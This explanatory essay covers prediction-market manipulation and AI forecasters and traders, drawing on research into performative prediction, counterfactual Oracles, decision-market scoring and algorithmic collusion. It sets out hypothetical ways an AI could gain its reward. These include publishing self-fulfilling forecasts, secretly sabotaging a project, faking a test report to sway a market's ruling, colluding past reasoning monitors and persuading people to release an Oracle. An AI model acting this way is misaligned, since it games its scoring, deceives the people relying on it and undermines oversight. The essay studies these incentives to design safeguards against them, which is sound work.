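On 14 August 2026, Polymarket began settling its five-minute contracts by comparing 60-second average prices instead of single prices, so a push in the last ten seconds moves the result by only a sixth as much. After the change, the rise in late trading fell to 13 per cent and prices no longer bounced back. When the favourite was priced at 90 per cent or more, an upset followed a burst against it 2.5 per cent of the time, compared with 2.0 per cent in unflagged contracts. Just before the change, those figures were 27 and 0.7 per cent. Dai and colleagues found little sign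 that manipulators had switched to pushing for the whole minute.

This is good evidence that averaging works, but it doesn't settle how much of the earlier trading was manipulation. Averaging also reduces a dealer's need to hedge in the last few seconds, so innocent bursts of trading would have shrunk too. Dai and colleagues suggest other remedies, including a random closing time, limits on bet size and a tax on late trades in the underlying asset.

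Dealers on Polymarket seem to have protected themselves before the rules changed. As evenly priced contracts neared their end, the volume of offers close to the current price fell by almost two thirds compared with other contracts. This limits n, because a manipulator who arrives late finds few contracts for sale, but it also leaves fewer offers for everyone else.

### Arbiters who hold bets

A river gauge or a price feed can settle some bets, but somebody has to decide whether working software that lacks one feature counts as "finished on time". If that person has bet on the answer, they can win by ruling in their own favor, without changing the project.

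The manager has a stake in the ruling if she sponsors the market. Suppose a market on B opened at 50 per cent and closed at 80, with b at $100. She owes traders $47 if she rules that the project was on time, but they owe her about $92 if she rules that it was late. She is therefore about $139 better off ruling it late, so traders should want someone else to make the ruling.

One alternative is to have a panel of arbiters rule on the outcome. Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock (2016), in *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets*, consider markets whose arbiters may have traded anonymously. If 70% of the arbiters vote "yes", each contract pays 70 cents, instead of a dollar or nothing. With ten arbiters, one vote changes each contract's value by 10 cents, so an arbiter who holds 5,000 contracts can gain $500 by voting falsely. If a majority vote decided whether each contract paid a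 dollar or nothing, he could gain $5,000 whenever his vote was decisive.

Freeman and colleagues use trading fees to pay arbiters for honest votes. They pair each arbiter with another and pay him only if the two votes match. If both vote "yes", each gets k × (1 − c), and if both vote "no", each gets k × c, where k is a constant that sets the size of the payments. The number c lies between two estimates of the chance that the other arbiter votes "yes", one made by an arbiter who has seen evidence for "yes" and the other by an arbiter who has seen evidence for "no".

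An existing version of this scheme sets c equal to the market's closing price, which can leave arbiters with almost no incentive to report one of the answers honestly. Freeman and colleagues give an example about whether a candidate leads in the polls. A tenth of arbiters read only sources that always say "no", another tenth read only sources that always say "yes", and the market closes at 89 per cent. An arbiter who finds that the candidate leads can expect at most a 90 per cent chance that his partner agrees, so he earns only 0.01 × k more by honestly answering "yes" than by lying. If he has bet on "no", he will probably lie. An arbiter who finds that the candidate trails would lose about 0.79 × k by lying.

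They therefore set c halfway between the two chances, here at about 50 per cent, so that a lie costs either arbiter about 0.4 × k. In general, a lie costs k times half the gap between the two chances. For that loss to offset a gain of $500, k must be at least $1,000 divided by the gap.

| How clear the question is | Other arbiter's chance of voting "yes" | Smallest k | Average pay for each arbiter |
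|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95% if you saw "yes", 5% if you saw "no" | $1,111 | $528 |
| Doubtful | 55% if you saw "yes", 45% if you saw "no" | $10,000 | $2,750 |

Paying ten arbiters would cost about $5,300 for the clear question and $27,500 for the doubtful one. With a 2 per cent fee on the money that traders put at risk, the market would need trades worth about $264,000 in the first case and $1.4 million in the second. An arbiter with 5,000 contracts would have to be a small part of either market. Freeman and colleagues similarly conclude that ordinary fees can pay for honesty if questions are clear and no arbiter does much of the trading.

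The scheme needs a limit on what each arbiter can bet, since a big enough bet would outweigh any payment. Freeman and colleagues think it reasonable to assume such a limit if the operator assigns arbiters only after trading closes, because traders then don't know which contracts they will judge. The fee also helps, because a contract at 99 cents costs about $1.01 with a 2 per cent fee. Nobody gains by pushing the price of an event that is sure to happen all the way to a dollar, so the opposite contract never becomes almost free.

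The guarantee covers an arbiter who expects the others to vote honestly, but not a group that agrees on a false answer, since its members would collect the matching payments as well as their winnings. It also assumes that the arbiters are different people, so a resolver made up of several copies of one language model would not qualify. The price also depends on how often arbiters are wrong. If everyone knows that the project was on time, but a fifth of the arbiters usually get such questions wrong, the contract is worth 80 cents. A manager comparing two developers would need to know that arbiters are equally reliable about both.

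### What the rules cover

US law requires every contract on a regulated futures exchange to be "not readily susceptible to manipulation". Dai and colleagues report that staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator, reaffirmed in 2026 that this applies to contracts on events. The requirement limits what an exchange may list, which gives the exchange a reason to choose a settlement source that is hard to manipulate, but it doesn't ban trading by people who can affect the event.

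Exchanges settle their contracts on different kinds of prices. MGR Online reports that Kalshi, which the CFTC regulates, settled its contracts on a 60-second average from the start and detected between 150 and 250 suspicious trades per quarter in 2026. CME Group, a large futures exchange, settles its hourly contracts on an average over the last 30 or 60 seconds. Nasdaq's new yes-or-no options on its 100-company index use the price from the closing auction, which combines many people's orders. Polymarket's original contracts used a single price every five minutes, which made them unusually easy to exploit.

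Limits on who may bet, or how much, work only if the operator knows who its customers are. Dai and colleagues counted 243,155 accounts in the five-minute contracts but couldn't tell how many people controlled them.

A company that runs its own market has an easier task, because it knows who its staff are. The manager could bar the developers and their close colleagues from trading on the deadline, but they know the most about it. She could instead let them bet only on finishing on time. They would then gain by working harder, but anyone on the team who expected a delay could only stay out of the market, so the price would tend to be too high.

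## Does a scored AI forecaster gain by changing what it predicts?

The trader at the river gate had to change the water level himself to win his bet, but a forecaster can sometimes change an event just by publishing a forecast. Suppose a developer trains an AI system with the logarithmic score, and a newspaper publishes the system's forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run. There is no market and no other forecaster. If the forecast is 10 per cent, most depositors leave their money in the bank, and the chance of a run is 10 per cent. If the forecast is 95 per cent, they rush to withdraw their money, and the chance is 95 per cent.

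Both forecasts are accurate, but their expected scores differ:

forecast of 10 per cent: 0.1 × log 0.1 + 0.9 × log 0.9 ≈ −0.33

forecast of 95 per cent: 0.95 × log 0.95 + 0.05 × log 0.05 ≈ −0.20

Scores closer to zero are better, so the run earns the better score. The lone expert in Othman and Sandholm's example also gained by making the outcome more predictable, but he had to lie about one of the actions, whereas the AI here never has to publish a false number.

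A performative prediction is one that affects the event it predicts. The result that strictly proper scores reward honest forecasts assumes that the forecast has no such effect. One of the early papers on scoring, from 1956, stated this assumption explicitly, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*.

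### From AI Oracles to performative prediction

AI safety researchers came to the problem through Oracles, AI systems confined to answering questions. They hoped a powerful system would do less harm if it couldn't act. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, objected that such a system can still affect the world through its answers. As a worst case, they assumed that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it.

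In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" in work on machine learning models that change the data they will later face. They distinguished two ways such a model can be good. A performatively optimal model has the best score when each model is scored on the data it would itself produce. A performatively stable model has the best score of any model on the data it produced, so retraining it on those data would change nothing. In the bank example, forecasts of 10 and 95 per cent are both stable, but 10 per cent is not optimal.

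Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, asked which scoring rules would still reward accurate forecasts. Their version of the bank run uses a smooth curve. If p is the forecast, then

chance of a run = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent are accurate. The table shows the logarithmic scores for these and for one inaccurate forecast.

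| Forecast | Actual chance of a run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | −0.33 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.67 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.33 |
| 97% | 94% | −0.25 |

Forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent score equally well, but neither scores best. An AI that maximised its expected score would forecast about 97 per cent, which would make a run very likely and still overstate the risk. Raising the forecast slightly above 90 per cent barely reduces its accuracy at first, and it makes a run more certain and easier to predict.

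### How far can the forecast be from the truth?

An AI can also raise its expected score by influencing the outcome when only one forecast is accurate. Suppose an AI forecasts the chance of a petrol shortage, and drivers who read the forecast fill their tanks early. The chance of a shortage is 30 per cent plus half the forecast, so the only accurate forecast is 60 per cent, with an expected score of −0.67. If the AI forecasts 82 per cent, the chance rises to 71 per cent and the expected score improves to −0.64.

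Call the forecast's influence the number of points by which the actual chance rises when the forecast rises by one point. In the petrol example it is 0.5. Under the logarithmic rule, the forecast p with the best expected score satisfies

p − actual chance = influence × p × (1 − p) × log (p ÷ (1 − p))

unless it is 0 or 100 per cent. The right-hand side is zero only if the influence is zero or the forecast is exactly 50 per cent. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate.

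The formula also implies that if the influence is never more than 0.1, the forecast differs from the actual chance by at most about 2 percentage points under the logarithmic rule and 5 under the quadratic rule. Two different forecasts can both be accurate only if the actual chance moves, on average, as much as the forecast does between them. That is plausible for bank runs and other panics, but most published forecasts probably have much less effect.

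Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 settings with five possible outcomes and found that errors of more than 5 to 10 per cent were common under the quadratic rule. They drew the forecast's effects at random, and these were usually large, so the results are a poor guide to the size of errors in practice.

### Can a better score remove the incentive?

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) proposes a simple class of scoring rules for events with two outcomes that doesn't reward this kind of manipulation. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for any event with two outcomes. If the developer knows a limit on how much the forecast can influence the event, she can choose a scoring rule that keeps the best-scoring forecast as close to the actual chance as she likes.

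Such a rule makes the stakes extremely uneven. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a human expert who could gain millions of dollars by being accurate when the probability is near two thirds, but only a few cents when it is near one half. They prove that every rule with a strong enough guarantee has this problem, and they warn that an AI trained with such a rule might forecast badly wherever the stakes are low. The rule would also still favour either the highest or the lowest of several accurate forecasts. A developer could set it up to favour the lowest chance of a bank run, but she would have to decide in advance which outcome was better. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the errors as small as she likes.

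Boeken and colleagues change what the score measures. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster's average penalty is

(forecast − actual chance)² + actual chance × (1 − actual chance)

The first part measures the error in the forecast, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. The AI can reduce the second part by causing a run. Boeken and colleagues estimate that part from the outcomes and subtract it. Every accurate forecast then has an average penalty of zero, so the AI has no reason to prefer a forecast of 95 per cent to one of 10 per cent, or the reverse.

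The estimate needs at least two outcomes that follow from the same forecast. A traffic service could collect them by publishing the same forecast on many similar mornings. The incentive is most dangerous when a newspaper forecasts a run on one particular bank, but the newspaper could not collect two such outcomes.

Sometimes no forecast can be accurate. In another example from Boeken and colleagues, officials impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 infections is above 50 per cent, and distancing always prevents them. A high forecast therefore leads to few infections and a low one to many. The forecaster can avoid this problem by giving one forecast with distancing and one without, because publishing them doesn't change the outcome that either describes. But the officials use the two forecasts to choose, so the forecaster can again profit by influencing their choice,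 as in a decision market. Hudson proposes making forecasters compete to address this.

Boeken and colleagues also propose a solution for a single forecaster, which adds a small score to the shares that Oesterheld and Conitzer recommend. Suppose the manager knows that the developers' chances of finishing on time differ by more than 5 percentage points. She gives the AI one point if the project is on time, plus 0.05 times a strictly proper score that runs from 0 to 1. The AI can't gain more than 0.05 by steering her to the more predictable developer, and it would lose more than that on the project, so it does best by recommending the better developer and forecasting that developer's work accurately. If the two are almost equally good, the extra score has to be tiny.

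### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a more direct remedy, the counterfactual Oracle. After the AI makes its forecast, a random draw decides whether anyone will see it. Usually the developer switches the AI off with a score of zero, and only then do people read the forecast. Occasionally she hides the forecast from everyone, and a program waits for the event and scores it:

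pay = score if nobody reads the forecast, and zero otherwise

The AI is scored only when nobody reads its forecast, and an unread forecast can't change the chance of a bank run. A strictly proper score therefore again rewards accuracy, and the AI's best policy is to forecast how likely a run would be if nobody read the forecast. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a diagram of the causes of the AI's reward, which has no path from the actual world to the reward.

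The forecasts that people do read may then be inaccurate. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, a company made a fixed profit. If people saw it, the company made 70 per cent of that profit plus 60 per cent of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if people saw a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on the predictions nobody saw, but not on the ones people saw.

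Forecasting what would happen if nobody read the forecast is a drawback for a newspaper whose readers want to know what will happen now that it is public. This matters less for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that people want forecasts of risks to be self-negating. A forecast of the damage if nobody reads the warning tells them what they need to prevent.

The method has other conditions:

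- The outcome must still be observable when nobody reads the forecast. If a doctor asks whether a treatment will work, someone must try the treatment even when the answer is hidden.
- Nobody may put the same question to a second Oracle after hiding the first one's answer. The first would otherwise be forecasting a world in which people read the second.
- The AI must be unable to manipulate the program that scores it.

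The AI also learns only from hidden forecasts. If the developer hides one in a hundred, she needs a hundred forecasts for each one she can use in training. And if readers expect a forecast every morning, a missing one may alarm them. The variant in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* hides answers only in the imagined world the AI uses for planning. This avoids missing forecasts, but their accuracy is then limited by how well the AI models a world that never occurs.

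Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits the AI to a short list of safe answers. This makes it harder for the AI to persuade people to release it, but an AI that can only answer "run" or "no run" can still start a panic by answering "run".

### Would training produce such a forecaster?

An incentive in the score affects an AI only if training responds to it. Ordinary training adjusts a model in small steps, moving it towards the forecast that would have scored better on the outcome that occurred. It treats that outcome as fixed, even if a different forecast would have changed it.

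A developer could retrain the network in the companies experiment on published results instead. For the company with an unread profit of 6, the network's predictions would go from 6 to 7.8, then to 8.9 and 9.5, and settle at 10.5, where the prediction is accurate. With the curve for the bank run, training would settle at 10 per cent if it started below 60, and at 90 if it started above 60. It could still end in a run, but because of where it started, not because a run scores better.

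Oesterheld and colleagues contrast this with methods that try out forecasts and reinforce the ones that scored well, as many forms of reinforcement learning do. Those scores reflect the forecast's effect on the event, so these methods tend towards the 97 per cent forecast. This can happen only if people read the forecasts before the events occur. If a developer trains the AI only on questions whose answers are already known, its forecasts cannot affect the outcomes.

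Hudson lists four routes by which the behaviour could arise even if nobody trains for it directly:

1. **Search.** The AI may compare possible forecasts and publish the one with the best expected score. If it understands depositors well, it will find the forecast that causes a run.
2. **Selection among models.** A developer may train several versions and keep the best scorer, or customers may do this by choosing between companies. An alarmist version could win without having looked for a way to influence anyone.
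3. **Generalisation from historical data.** On past events, an AI that reports its beliefs behaves exactly like one that reports whatever will score best. The two differ only when people start reading the forecasts, so a test on past events can't tell them apart.
4. **Other training methods.** Developers may one day build powerful models by some process that doesn't adjust them in small steps, and the reassuring argument about ordinary training wouldn't apply.

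Selection is slow when events are rare. In the example with forecasts of 10 and 95 per cent, each version would need about 200 comparable forecasts before the gap in their average scores was twice its standard error. No newspaper covers that many shaky banks, but a traffic or sales forecaster could make that many forecasts in days.

The best-known early experiments on selection are by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), who simulated a system that recommends content to users and can change which users it has. Adding an outer layer of training that selected for performance could lead the system to improve its results by changing its users. This supports the second route, but the simulation was a toy one and involved recommendations rather than forecasts.

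Among Hudson's networks, steering the simulated manager was also self-reinforcing, because the less accurate a network's forecast for an action was, the more it gained by making sure the manager didn't choose that action. But Hudson's training deliberately rewarded influence, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether ordinary training would start to reward it.

None of these experiments used a language model, and none shows a forecaster altering real events to improve its score. Such behaviour would be hard to spot in ordinary records. If an AI gives a bank run a 95 per cent chance and the run happens, it looks like a good forecaster, because nobody can observe what depositors would have done after a forecast of 10 per cent.

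## Could an AI trader profitably game a market that rewards it?

An AI trader could profit by gaming a market, and how depends on what its reward measures. In the bank-run example, the forecaster could affect the event only by publishing a number. An AI trader may have other ways to influence the event, such as writing part of the software whose deadline the market is about. It may also be able to move the price that its developer uses to judge it.

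### Reward from the outcome or from the price

Suppose a logarithmic market with b at $1,000 gives an event a 50 per cent chance. This is the true chance, but an AI can secretly raise it to 90 per cent. If the market pays when the event resolves, the AI can raise the chance, buy until the price reaches 90 per cent, and expect to earn

0.9 × b × log (0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × b × log (0.1 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.37 × b

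or $368. It would earn the same by lowering the chance to 10 per cent and selling. The reward depends on how far the AI can move the event from the current price, and a small influence is worth little. Raising the chance from 50 to 60 per cent would earn only $20.

The formula pays more for outcomes that the market rated unlikely. If the market price implies an 80 per cent chance that a project will succeed, an AI that can guarantee success earns $223 by doing so, while one that can guarantee failure earns $1,609.

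Other traders might know that the AI can influence the event. If they expect it to raise the chance to 90 per cent, they will push the price there first. The AI can then sell, leave the event alone, and expect to earn $511. The AI therefore needs to keep secret only whether it will raise or lower the chance.

An AI paid on the market price can show a profit without influencing the event. Suppose its developer values the AI's contracts at the closing price instead of waiting for the outcome. Raising the price from 50 to 90 per cent takes about 2,197 contracts and costs $1,609. At 90 cents each, the contracts are worth $1,978, so the AI shows a profit of $368, although the event's chance is still 50 per cent. The table assumes that nobody trades afterwards.

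| What the AI does | Expected reward if paid on the outcome | Reward if paid on the closing price |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 |
| Buys to 90% and leaves the event alone | −$511 | +$368 |
| Raises the event's chance to 90% and buys to 90% | +$368 | +$368 |

A rival paid in the same way could thwart the price-paid AI by pushing the price from 90 down to 10 per cent. The rival would show a profit of $1,758, while the first AI's contracts would show a loss of $1,390. Each AI therefore has an incentive to trade last, unless the rivals are copies that cooperate.

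A developer might also use the price to train an AI that doesn't trade. Suppose the AI writes business plans, and its reward is the market's estimate that each plan will succeed. It then gains by writing plans that traders overrate.

Developers might reward an AI trader based on market prices because outcomes can take years. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) explains why traders also dislike waiting. Someone who pays 50 cents for a contract she thinks is worth 60 expects to gain 10 cents, whether the event resolves tomorrow or in five years. If she put the 50 cents in a bond paying 4 per cent a year, she would earn about 11 cents over five years without the risk.

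In Maresca's simulation, language models traded contracts that resolved in either four days or two years. They put 75 per cent of their wealth into the market with the shorter wait and 17 per cent with the longer one. Paying interest on their contracts raised the share back to 62 per cent and removed about 83 per cent of the loss in price accuracy. That loss was small, since the longer wait added only 0.72 percentage points of bias. If real traders respond in the same way, a sponsor may be able to avoid rewarding the AI for moving the price by paying interest and waiting for the outcome.

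### Do the remedies survive secret influence?

Random choice, zero-sum scoring and payment in shares of the result are all meant to stop forecasters from steering a decision. The proofs for these methods assume that the chance of each outcome is fixed once the decision maker has chosen an action. They don't cover a forecaster who can secretly change that chance, so the figures below are inferences from the payment formulas, not published results.

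In the earlier example of the manager hiring a developer, the market correctly gives A a 70 per cent chance of finishing on time and B an 80 per cent chance, and b is $100. An AI coding assistant will work with whichever developer she hires, and it can secretly add faults that cut the chance of finishing on time to 10 per cent.

| How the manager pays the AI | What sabotage adds to its expected pay |
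|---|---|
| Decision market with the max rule | +$35, or +$115 if it first pushes A's price below 10% |
| Random choice with scaled pay | +$194 |
| Zero-sum scoring against one honest forecaster | +$115 |
| Shares in the project | −$63 |

Random choice with scaled pay does worst. It still removes the profit from steering, but on average it pays the AI as if both markets had settled. The AI therefore earns $115 from selling B and $79 from selling A, even though it has to sabotage only the project that goes ahead.

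Under zero-sum scoring, the AI forecasts 10 per cent for B and the honest forecaster gives 80. Under the optimistic-max rule the manager ignores the lower forecast and hires B, and the AI wins $115 from the other forecaster. Hudson's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that all the forecasters know the true chances and here only the AI does. If the other forecaster were a copy of the AI and the two cared about their combined pay, sabotage would earn them nothing, because that total is always zero.

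Hudson also describes how a vague list of actions can give a forecaster influence. A professor asks for forecasts about several restaurants without saying what she would order at each. The forecaster can predict that she won't enjoy one of them, which leads her to order something cheap there. More detailed options reduce this influence, and Hudson shows that the professor can find the best option by repeatedly halving the list, so a thousand options take about ten comparisons. But the added detail helps only with influence that works through the professor's own choices, so the coding assistant can still sabotage a project that the manager has described in full.

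Shares are the only scheme in the table that makes sabotage unprofitable. With the prices used earlier, the AI expects $64 if B has an 80 per cent chance of finishing on time and $1 if B has a 10 per cent chance. It would gain $26 by secretly raising B's chance from 80 to 95 per cent, which the manager would presumably welcome.

Shares are vulnerable because they pay for the recorded result. Suppose the AI can fake the test report on A's work, so that A has a 99 per cent chance of a ruling that the project was on time. The AI can expect $98 for recommending A, compared with $64 for recommending B honestly. Shares therefore still work when the AI can influence the work, but not when it can influence the ruling. In that case they even reward it for recommending the action whose result is easiest to fake.

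Two other designs protect against narrower kinds of influence. If the manager pays for forecasts of a sealed coding test, sabotaging the project earns the AI nothing, although it could still profit by reading or altering the test results. Hiding some forecasts and scoring only those stops the AI from changing the event through its published forecasts, but not from acting on the event directly if it can.

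### Reward size and the risk of being caught

Influencing an outcome is profitable for an AI, as for any trader, only if the gain exceeds the cost of the act plus the expected penalty. In the example of the 50 per cent event, the gain is $368. If influence costs the AI nothing and the operator catches one attempt in ten, the penalty must exceed $3,680 to make the attempt unprofitable. A fine on the developer deters the AI only if the developer then changes the AI's reward or its access.

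A cap on the AI's bets limits what it can gain by manipulating an event. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes a trading system in which a language model makes the forecasts, but separate software decides which markets to enter, how much to bet and when risk limits apply. The model can't override these decisions. This separation is meant to prevent losses, but it would also limit the model's gain from manipulation.

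A capped trader can still do well by changing an unlikely result. With b at $1,000, making an event certain is worth at most $693 if its price is 50 per cent, but $2,996 if its price is 5 per cent. A large upset should therefore attract attention, particularly if the trader had access to the event. The link is harder to see if one copy of a model trades and another does the work that affects the result.

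Reading an AI's written reasoning may not be enough to catch it gaming a market. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Lee and Park, 2026) found that monitoring this reasoning missed collusion among language-model agents that set prices. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents in an OpenAI evaluation seemed driven mainly by interest in how the scorer worked. Villani (2026), in the legal news service Law360, reports lawyers' view that regulators' investigators are also starting to use AI, effectively the same technology that would-be bad actors have tried to exploit in prediction markets.

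### When the other traders share a model

Other traders may fail to correct a manipulated price if they run on the same model and make the same mistakes. Begin, Gho and colleagues tested this in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) with ten traders, all running Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta.

The traders used a logarithmic market with b set to 100 to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 50 questions from a set designed around common misconceptions. Each trader started with $100, traded in three rounds per question, and kept its winnings and losses for later questions. It saw the current price and bet only if its confidence in its answer was higher than that answer's price.

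The traders' errors had a correlation of 0.70. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.70) ≈ 1.4

Adding more copies hardly changes this number. Markets with 5 to 40 traders chose the right answer 66 to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for a single copy. Across four model families, the correlation was about 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Mixing models therefore helps, but ten different models with a correlation of 0.40 would still be equivalent to only about 2.2 independent forecasters.

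Much of the similarity appears to come from preference optimisation, a training stage that favours answers that people prefer or a reward model scores highly. In one family of models, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. Begin and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of questions may exaggerate the problem, because models trained on similar text tend to learn the same misconceptions.

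They also told some of the traders to work out the true answer and bet against it. For comparison, they had a similar group of models debate each question instead of trading.

| Adversaries among the ten | Market's accuracy | Debate's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

The market did slightly better than guessing even with nine adversaries. One likely reason is that a trader who bets against the truth loses money and has less to bet on later questions. The adversaries were also often wrong about the truth, so some of their bets helped the market.

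In another test, adversaries had to skip a bet if the price of the true answer was above 65 per cent. With eight adversaries, accuracy rose from 55 to 77 per cent, and the adversaries skipped 46 per cent of their trades. Begin and colleagues conclude that adversaries deter themselves because moving a market costs more as it becomes more confident.

That conclusion goes beyond the experiment. The program, not the models, applied the rule, using the answer key. It removed adversaries' bets when the market was right and allowed them when the market was wrong or unsure. On questions the model gets wrong, an adversary that bets against its own belief bets on the right answer. This probably explains how a market with eight adversaries could beat one with none.

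The adversaries weren't trying to make money, and every trader followed a fixed betting formula. The experiment is therefore good evidence that copies add little information, but it provides little evidence about whether an AI seeking profit would manipulate a market. The model was also far weaker than the best systems of 2026.

Shared errors matter to a manipulator mostly because they make other traders less likely to correct a false price. If one copy of an AI overrates a developer, the others probably will too, so a thousand copies may provide less independent opinion than they appear to. The problem could be worse in a self-resolving market, which settles on the last forecast instead of the actual outcome. Copies that share a mistake would reward each other for it, and copies that cooperate could agree on a false final price. Both points are inferences, because Begin and colleagues settled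 every market on the correct answer.

### Algorithms that learn to trade less

Traders can also gain by acting together without an agreement. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies this in a simulated financial market.

Their market extends the Albert Kyle model that Hanson and Oprea used. Two informed traders know what an asset is worth, others trade for unrelated reasons, and everyone pays the same price. The more the informed traders buy, the higher the price and the less they earn on each contract. Suppose good news makes the asset worth $12 more than expected, and every 100 contracts bought raises the price by $1. If the price always responds this way, their formulas give the following results.

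| What the informed traders do | Contracts | Rise in price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 400 each | $8.00 | $1,600 each |
| Act as a cartel | 300 each | $6.00 | $1,800 each |
| One keeps to 300 while the other buys 450 | 300 and 450 | $7.50 | $1,350 and $2,025 |

Each trader is tempted to cheat on the cartel, so it shouldn't last unless something discourages cheating. The cartel also hurts the public, because the price reflects only half of the news, compared with two thirds under competition.

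Dou and colleagues replaced the two traders with Q-learning programs. Each program keeps a table with an estimated long-run profit for every combination of situation and trade size. At first it mostly chooses sizes at random, and later it mostly picks the size with the highest estimate. After each trade, it updates the entry for that situation and trade size. The programs couldn't communicate and weren't told they had an opponent. Their only inputs were the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price.

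They measured collusion on a scale from 0, for competitive profits, to 1, for the profits of a perfect cartel. The programs reached collusive profits in two ways across a wide range of settings.

When there was little random trading, the two programs learned something close to punishment. If the last price had moved only moderately with the asset's value, both held back. If it had moved strongly, which suggests that someone had traded aggressively, both traded aggressively for a while. This stopped working when random trading dominated the market, because the price no longer revealed what the other trader had done.

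In noisy markets the programs colluded because of a flaw in how they learned. An aggressive trade loses a lot if random orders push the price the wrong way. The program then sets a low profit estimate for trades of that size and rarely tries them again, so the estimate stays too low. But it repeats trades that made money by luck, which corrects estimates that are too high. Both programs end up trading cautiously, and each benefits from the other's caution. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

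In both cases prices became less informative and trading became more costly for everyone else. Collusion fell as the number of informed traders rose. When there was less random trading, the punishment strategy grew stronger and the learning flaw weaker, so a regulator who reduces one may encourage the other.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, argues that "collusion" means a secret agreement, so the word makes no sense where there is no agreement or intent. Dou and colleagues accept that an earlier definition of collusion may exclude the learning flaw. The objection matters legally, because courts look for communication or shared intent, but the choice of word doesn't change the effect on prices.

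*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* tests whether language-model traders enforce their cooperation, which fits the definition of collusion more closely than inferring it from high profits. It also lists studies that found language models colluding in pricing, in auctions and in dividing up a market, though less when the models differed. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes one of these studies, in which language models acted as sellers in simulated auctions. They colluded more when they could talk to each other, and instructions about oversight or urgency changed their behaviour.

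The result from Dou and colleagues doesn't carry over directly to a logarithmic market. Their cartel earns more by buying less, because everyone pays the same price. Under a market scoring rule, such as the logarithmic one, the total pay of a series of traders depends only on the first and last forecasts, so two colluders with the same information maximise their joint pay by leaving the price at their true belief. This inference from the payment formula doesn't cover colluders who mislead other traders and profit from their mistakes, colluders who influence the event, or markets in which traders deal with each other at a single price.

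### Language models as judges

An AI trader could also profit from influencing the ruling on a market's outcome, or just from predicting mistakes in it. This matters more as operators consider using language models to make these rulings. Polymarket treats a proposed result as correct unless someone disputes it, in which case holders of a crypto token called UMA decide by a vote that takes two to four days. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) reports that an automated alternative from UMA is right about 90 per cent of the time and costs about half a cent per ruling.

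Kota tested three language models on 1,189 questions from Kalshi whose markets closed after May 2025. For each question, the models received the same evidence, drawn from up to ten web sources published no later than a day after the result. Always answering "no" would have been right 59 per cent of the time.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.4% |
| Three models voting, weighted by confidence | 83.4% |
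| Three models voting after a debate | 76.1% |

Voting added only one point because the models tended to make the same mistakes, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.69. By the formula above, three such models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Debate made the results worse because confident models with the wrong answer led models with the right answer to change it. Accuracy varied by subject, from 93 per cent on sports to 58 per cent on companies.

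Kota suggests letting the models rule on a question only when they all agree with high confidence, and sending the rest to people. The models agreed in this way on 47 per cent of questions and were right on 97.9 per cent of those. That still leaves about 12 wrong rulings among the roughly 560 questions they would decide.

*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five models on harder cases, 259 disputed Polymarket markets. Each model was asked to rule on every market after searching for information available before the token holders' vote. The best model agreed with the vote in 89.6 per cent of cases and the worst in 71.4 per cent.

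These figures measure agreement with the voters, who may have been wrong. One disputed Polymarket market, with more than $200 million of trading, was on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit by the end of June 2025. He wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers to a NATO summit, and the voters ruled that this wasn't a suit. A model could predict that ruling even if it was wrong. Models may also have read public arguments about the dispute, which could reveal how the vote was likely to go.

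Neither study included a trader who was trying to fool the resolver. An AI with a large bet could publish a false report where the resolver's search would find it, or write an argument aimed at the model's known weaknesses. The spread of confident errors in Kota's debates suggests that such arguments might work, but nobody tested that directly. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes markets that pay traders to submit evidence and can settle on that evidence. It treats verifying the evidence as a separate problem and finds the usual method, paying people whose reports match, unsuitable. Traders who supply the evidence that decides their own bets have a reason to fabricate it.

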